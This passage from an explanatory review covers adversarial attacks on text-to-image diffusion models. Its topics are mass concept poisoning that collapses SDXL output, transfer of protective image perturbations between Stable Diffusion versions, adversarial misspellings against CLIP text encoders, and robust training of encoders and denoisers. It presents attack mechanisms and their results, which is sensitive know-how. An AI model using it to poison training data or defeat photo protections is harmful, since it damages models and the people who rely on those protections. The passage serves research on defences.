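Poisoning many concepts at once also degrades the images a model generates from prompts that nobody attacked. With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL's FID rose from 15 to 40, and with 500 it reached 47, close to the 49 of a model that outputs random noise. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why this happens.

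They treat cross-attention, which links words to picture regions, as a map between two networks of points. One network contains texts and the other images, and similar items lie close together in each. Ordinary training pairs are easy to fit because neighbouring texts go with neighbouring images:

$$D_{\text{image}}(x_1,x_2)\propto D_{\text{text}}(y_1,y_2)$$

Pairing "bird" with chandeliers breaks this rule, since "sparrow" still goes with birds. The model can learn one such exception. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attention map for "bird" took on the shape of a chandelier, and poisoning "fish" left birds intact. Ding and colleagues prove that a measure they call alignment difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that, beyond some point, no practical model has the capacity to fit all the exceptions. The model instead learns distorted averages, and many words end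 up mapped to latents that don't correspond to any sensible picture.

The argument depends on the limit on capacity. A perfect learner trained on pictures of both birds and chandeliers labeled "bird" would sometimes draw a bird and sometimes a chandelier, but never noise. The proof covers only the rise in difficulty, so the evidence linking it to collapse comes from experiments. In one of them, the attention maps for "seashell" and "balloon", two unpoisoned concepts, broke up into scattered dots as the number of poisoned concepts rose from 100 to 500.

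The share of bad data rose with the variety of contradictions, from 8 to 40 per cent of the 50,000 training images. Shan and colleagues likewise poisoned 250 concepts by adding 25,000 images to 100,000 clean ones. These demonstrations therefore don't establish whether the variety matters or just the amount of bad data. Spreading a fixed number of poisoned images over more concepts would separate the two.

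Ding and colleagues also report that models with unstable image encoders collapse more easily, because the instability amplifies the damage. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) builds on their account and adds a more local cause: attention can assign overlapping parts of the image to different poisoned concepts, which then interfere with each other as the image forms.

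## What transfer and robust training reveal about the cause

To help separate the explanations, researchers can test whether a perturbation made for one generator also disrupts another, or retrain one component to resist attacks and see whether the whole generator resists them better. So far, attacks on the image encoder have transferred best between generators that share that encoder. Making a text encoder or a denoiser more robust has reduced the damage but not eliminated it.

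### Predictions about transfer

If attacks exploit fragile patterns in ordinary photographs, they should transfer widely, so a perturbation made on Stable Diffusion should also disrupt a generator of a different design. In experiments on classifiers, however, attacks transferred poorly between models trained with different methods, which suggests one limit on transfer.

If attacks succeed because of a weak component, they should transfer much more narrowly. A perturbation that works by distorting the output of one image encoder should disrupt every generator that uses that encoder or a closely related one, and have little effect on other generators, even those trained on the same photographs.

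If prompt attacks depend on learned associations, an adversarial suffix that works on one model should work on any model trained on similar captions. Replacing the text encoder would then do little to prevent the attacks, but training on different captions might help.

The other explanations predict less about transfer. The linearity and geometry explanations imply that most large networks have adversarial examples, but not that an attack found on one network will work on another. Under the superposition explanation, transfer depends on whether two networks arrange their features in similar ways, as Stevinson and colleagues found in their toy models.

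Related generators usually share both components and training data, so a successful transfer between them often fits more than one explanation, and a failed transfer is more informative about the cause.

### Models with the same image encoder

Chen and colleagues tested transfer between several versions of Stable Diffusion and InstructPix2Pix, an editing model built on version 1.5. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a different text encoder and denoiser from version 1.4, but it kept the image encoder. The table gives FID for variations on perturbed images:

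| Loss, and model used to compute the perturbation | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 164 | 196 | 130 |
| Encoder loss, 1.4 | 182 | 233 | 156 |
| Encoder loss, 2.1 | 182 | 231 | 159 |
| Denoiser loss at all noise levels, 1.4 | 167 | 214 | 180 |
| Denoiser loss at all noise levels, 2.1 | 168 | 206 | 158 |
| Denoiser loss at high noise, 1.4 | 203 | 252 | 189 |
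| Denoiser loss at high noise, 2.1 | 167 | 202 | 161 |

With the encoder loss, the attacker's choice of version made almost no difference. The weak-component explanation predicts this, because both versions have the same encoder.

SDXL provides a stricter test of transfer because its image encoder has the same design as the earlier one but was retrained from scratch. In Park and colleagues' tests, PhotoGuard's perturbations protected faces almost equally well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but failed on SDXL. If fragile patterns common to all photographs were enough to explain the attack, some of the protection should have carried over to the retrained encoder. However, SDXL works with larger images, so resizing may have weakened the perturbations.

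*ID-Cloak* (2025), which protects one person's photographs with a single perturbation, fits the same pattern. It reports that the perturbation transfers in both directions between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 with only a slight loss, and attributes this to the similar way the two models compress images.

Attacks on the denoiser transfer less predictably. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* found that attacks made on Stable Diffusion 1 also work on Stable Diffusion 2, but not vice versa. Yet *Structure Disruption* (2025), which disturbs the denoiser's self-attention, had some success in the reverse direction. With its perturbations, made on version 2.0, faces repainted by version 1.5 scored 39.5 on PIQE, an automatic measure of distortion, compared with 23.4 for the control group. The direction of transfer therefore seems to depend on the attack as well as the models.

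Perturbations computed with the denoiser loss at all noise levels barely affected Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model they were made on, but raised InstructPix2Pix's FID from 130 to 180. This may be because InstructPix2Pix gives its denoiser a copy of the photograph's latent without added noise, so the perturbation reaches the denoiser at full strength. If so, the result supports the idea that added noise protects the denoiser from perturbations in ordinary editing.

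### What makes a substitute model useful

Attackers often compute a perturbation on one model, the substitute, and use it against another. Chen and colleagues point out that this also happens when both models have the same weights, because the denoiser loss measures the error at a single noise level, while an edit runs the denoiser many times. They therefore treat the denoiser at each noise level as a separate substitute for the whole editing process.

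They adapted a theorem about classifiers that gives a lower limit on the probability of transfer. Let $L_F$ be the substitute's loss and $L_G$ the target's. The limit rises when their gradients point in similar directions, which the theorem measures by the cosine similarity

$$S=\frac{\nabla L_F\cdot\nabla L_G}{\|\nabla L_F\|_2\,\|\nabla L_G\|_2}$$

It also rises when the losses are smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly. A loss is $\beta$-smooth if, for any two images,

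$$\|\nabla L(x_1)-\nabla L(x_2)\|_2\le\beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

When $\beta$ is small, the best direction at the original image is still nearly the best at the edge of the perturbation budget.

Measuring $\beta$ directly would have taken too much computation, so Chen and colleagues used gradient length as a proxy. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the gradient was shortest at high noise levels, which also produced the most effective perturbations. Version 2.1 had much longer gradients at all noise levels and was not a good substitute model at any of them.

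The experiments ruled out two other explanations for the high-noise attack's advantage. The attack wasn't simply faster, because 1,000 steps at all noise levels raised FID on version 1.4 only to 174, while 40 steps at high noise raised it to 203 and 500 steps raised it to 244. The advantage also remained when each attack used a single noise level, so it didn't come from gradients at different levels cancelling out.

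It is less certain that smoothness is the reason. A large gradient doesn't imply a large $\beta$, since a steep but perfectly linear loss has a $\beta$ of zero. Adding noise also multiplies the latent by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which shrinks the gradient at high noise levels regardless of the denoiser. PGD also ignores the gradient's size. High-noise attacks may work because only the broad layout of an image survives that much noise, so the attack has to change the layout, and that change would also survive the noise added during an edit. This would fit the opposite result for textual inversion, where high-noise perturbations worked worst and where Chen and colleagues suggest that fine detail matters more.

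A poor substitute can make two models look less alike than they are. Perturbations made on version 2.1 with the denoiser loss did little harm even to version 2.1, so their failure on other models doesn't show that those models have different weaknesses.

### Transfer to newer generators

*BlurGuard* reports that attacks transfer from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. This is hard to explain if attacks exploit a flaw in one encoder, because the newer models have different image encoders and also use transformers as denoisers.

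Kim, Nam and colleagues found that ordinary protective perturbations contain far more fine-grained variation than natural images do. Their method blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each region of the picture, so that the balance of coarse and fine patterns stays close to that of the original. If these smoother perturbations transfer better, image encoders may respond alike to coarse patterns and differently to the finest ones. That would support a limited version of the shared-features explanation. But coarse patterns also survive resizing better, which could produce the same result even if the encoders had no weakness in common.

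Research on the newest editors doesn't yet settle the question. *VETO* (2026) tests protection on FLUX.2, a transformer with 32 billion parameters, and on FIBO-Edit, which uses a vision-language model to expand the user's instruction. It includes PhotoGuard's encoder attack as a comparison but recomputes it for each editor's own encoder. The results therefore show how well the attack works when the attacker has the target model, but they don't test whether it transfers from older systems.

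The most relevant transfer result for pixel-space diffusion models comes from Shan and colleagues, who successfully attacked DeepFloyd, but they used poisoned training images with misleading captions, not protective perturbations. None of the transfer studies described here tests protective perturbations on an autoregressive generator, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, though less prominent work may include such tests.

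The evidence on captions is also indirect. Shahgir and colleagues got similar results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, which fits the learned-association explanation because both versions were trained on overlapping collections of web captions. But they ran a new search on each version, so the results don't show whether the same suffixes transfer. A direct test would be to train two generators with the same pictures and text encoder, one on web captions and the other on captions written by a vision-language model. If suffixes made for one mostly failed on the other, the captions would be the likely reason.

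### A more robust text encoder

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained CLIP's text encoder and put it into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL without changing anything else. For a caption $s$, they look for the misspelling $s'$ that moves the encoder's output furthest, then train the new encoder $f_\theta$ to give that misspelling the output that the original encoder $f_0$ gives the correct caption:

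$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_s\ \max_{s'\in N(s)}\ \|f_0(s)-f_\theta(s')\|_2^2$$

The set $N(s)$ contains captions with one changed character and no new English words. The new encoder's output stays close to the old one's, so the denoiser can use it without retraining.

To test the generators, they searched for misspellings that moved each encoder's output as far as possible. They then scored how well the pictures matched the original captions, which came from MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs:

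| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original encoder | SD 1.5, robust encoder | SDXL, original encoders | SDXL, robust encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

With two characters changed, the robust encoders prevented about a third of the loss in both generators. The gain was smaller elsewhere. On a second set of captions, with one character changed, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored slightly lower with the robust encoder (30.4) than with the original (30.7).

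The encoder's output improved more than the pictures did. After two changes to the caption, the robust encoder's output had a similarity of 0.73 to the output for the correct caption, compared with 0.33 for the original encoder. But the robust encoder could produce worse pictures even when the similarities were close. After three changes, it had a similarity of 0.60 and a picture score of 22.6, while the original had a similarity of 0.56 and a score of 27.5 after one change. Three typos may destroy more information than one. It may also matter that the training controls one summary vector for the whole caption, whereas the denoiser uses a separate vector for each token.

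The encoder seems to be weak partly because it had seen few misspellings. In a test that used CLIP to sort news articles by topic, training on random typos raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 percentage points, and training on carefully chosen typos raised it by 18.7. Random typos gave about half the benefit of chosen ones, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers gained almost nothing from random noise. An unfamiliar spelling splits a word into different tokens, so even a random typo can change the encoder's input substantially.

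The ban on new words matters because the encoder has to ignore typos while still responding to changes in meaning. Without the ban, "bear" can become "beer", and training then teaches the encoder to treat the two alike. In one comparison, CLIP's accuracy at recognising ordinary photographs fell from 74.7 to 65.5 per cent without the ban, but only to 72.6 per cent with it.

These experiments show that the text encoder contributes to failures on misspelled prompts. They don't show that it causes one noun to displace another, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues excluded attacks that add or replace whole words. Repeating the human-to-robot attacks with the robust encoder would help test this. If the attacks worked as well as before, the cause would more likely lie in the denoiser and its learned associations.

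### A denoiser that changes with its input

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same answer before and after a small perturbation (invariance). In *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong goal for a denoiser, whose output should change in step with its input (equivariance).

Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.5 and training adds noise of 0.3. Ignoring scaling factors, the denoiser receives 0.8 and should predict noise of 0.3, which leaves 0.5 when subtracted. If an attacker adds another 0.1, the denoiser receives 0.9 and should predict 0.4, which again leaves 0.5. An invariant denoiser would still predict 0.3 and leave 0.6, so the whole perturbation would remain in the picture.

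Their training loss adds a second term to the usual one:

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|_2^2+\lambda_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{adv}},t)-\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta\right]\big\|_2^2$$

Here $x_t^{\text{adv}}$ is the noisy picture with $\delta$ added to its noise, and $\lambda_t$ sets the weight of the new term. A single gradient step from a random starting point finds a $\delta$ that greatly changes the prediction. The limit on $\delta$ shrinks as the picture becomes clearer, because a large change at that stage could blend different kinds of picture together.

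When Briglia and colleagues trained a model for invariance on CIFAR-10, it failed completely, with an FID of 357 compared with 7 for ordinary training. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also argues that the adversarial training used for classifiers can't be applied directly to diffusion models, because a denoiser predicts quantities rather than categories.

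Briglia and colleagues tested the equivariant model by perturbing the partly generated image during generation. When a PGD attack changed the image at a quarter of the steps, FID (lower is better) was 56 for the ordinary model and 23 for the equivariant one. When the attack changed it at every step, FID was 248 for the ordinary model and 129 for the equivariant one. Ordinary training on noise had therefore left the denoiser more sensitive to perturbations than it needed to be.

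Robust training worsened FID when there was no attack, from 7 to 29 on CIFAR-10, from 3 to 20 on celebrity faces and from 10 to 57 on bedrooms. Each increase is at least fourfold, though Briglia and colleagues call it slight. The pictures were also smoother and had less background clutter. This is consistent with robust training removing fine details that are useful but fragile, but the model could also be averaging over similar pictures.

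The experiment has limited relevance to protected photographs because it used pixel-space diffusion models without prompts, and because someone who perturbs a photograph before posting it cannot alter the unfinished picture on another person's computer. A closer test would apply the same training to Stable Diffusion's denoiser, leave the image encoder unchanged and then try to edit protected photographs. If the encoder has already replaced the photograph's latent with a misleading one, a more robust denoiser should help the editor very little.

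### What a successful repair proves

Making a component robust can show that it contributes to a failure, but the size of the improvement doesn't show which component contributes most. Suppose the encoder magnifies a perturbation tenfold and the denoiser doubles it, for a total factor of 20. Halving either component's factor reduces the total to 10, even though the encoder's factor is five times the denoiser's.

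If adversarial training makes a component more robust, that doesn't show why the component was weak, because the training changes several properties at once. In experiments on classifiers and toy models, it made gradients smaller, discouraged models from using fragile patterns and reduced the overlap between features. The explanations based on linearity, non-robust features and superposition all predict that it should help.

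The most useful repair would be to Stable Diffusion's image encoder, but none of the studies described here uses adversarial training on it. In the closest work, Barrett and colleagues capped the Lipschitz constants of small autoencoders, and Peng and colleagues used adapters to realign a generator's encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also used robust versions of CLIP's image encoder, but Stable Diffusion doesn't use that network to make latents.

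Researchers could adapt the method that worked for text. They would train a new encoder $\mathcal{E}_\phi$ to give perturbed photographs the latents that the original encoder gives clean ones:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le b}\ \|\mathcal{E}_\phi(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x)\|_2^2$$

In this test, only the encoder would be changed, to make it less sensitive. If new attacks designed for the modified system could no longer spoil edits, the original encoder's sensitivity would be necessary for the attacks to work.

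Reconstruction quality could then help explain that sensitivity. An encoder that doesn't respond to any change within the budget can't record equally faint real details, such as skin texture. If making an encoder robust always removed such detail, the original was probably fragile because it stored faint but useful patterns. If the new encoder resisted attacks and its reconstructions stayed sharp, the original's weakness was an avoidable result of how the developers trained it.
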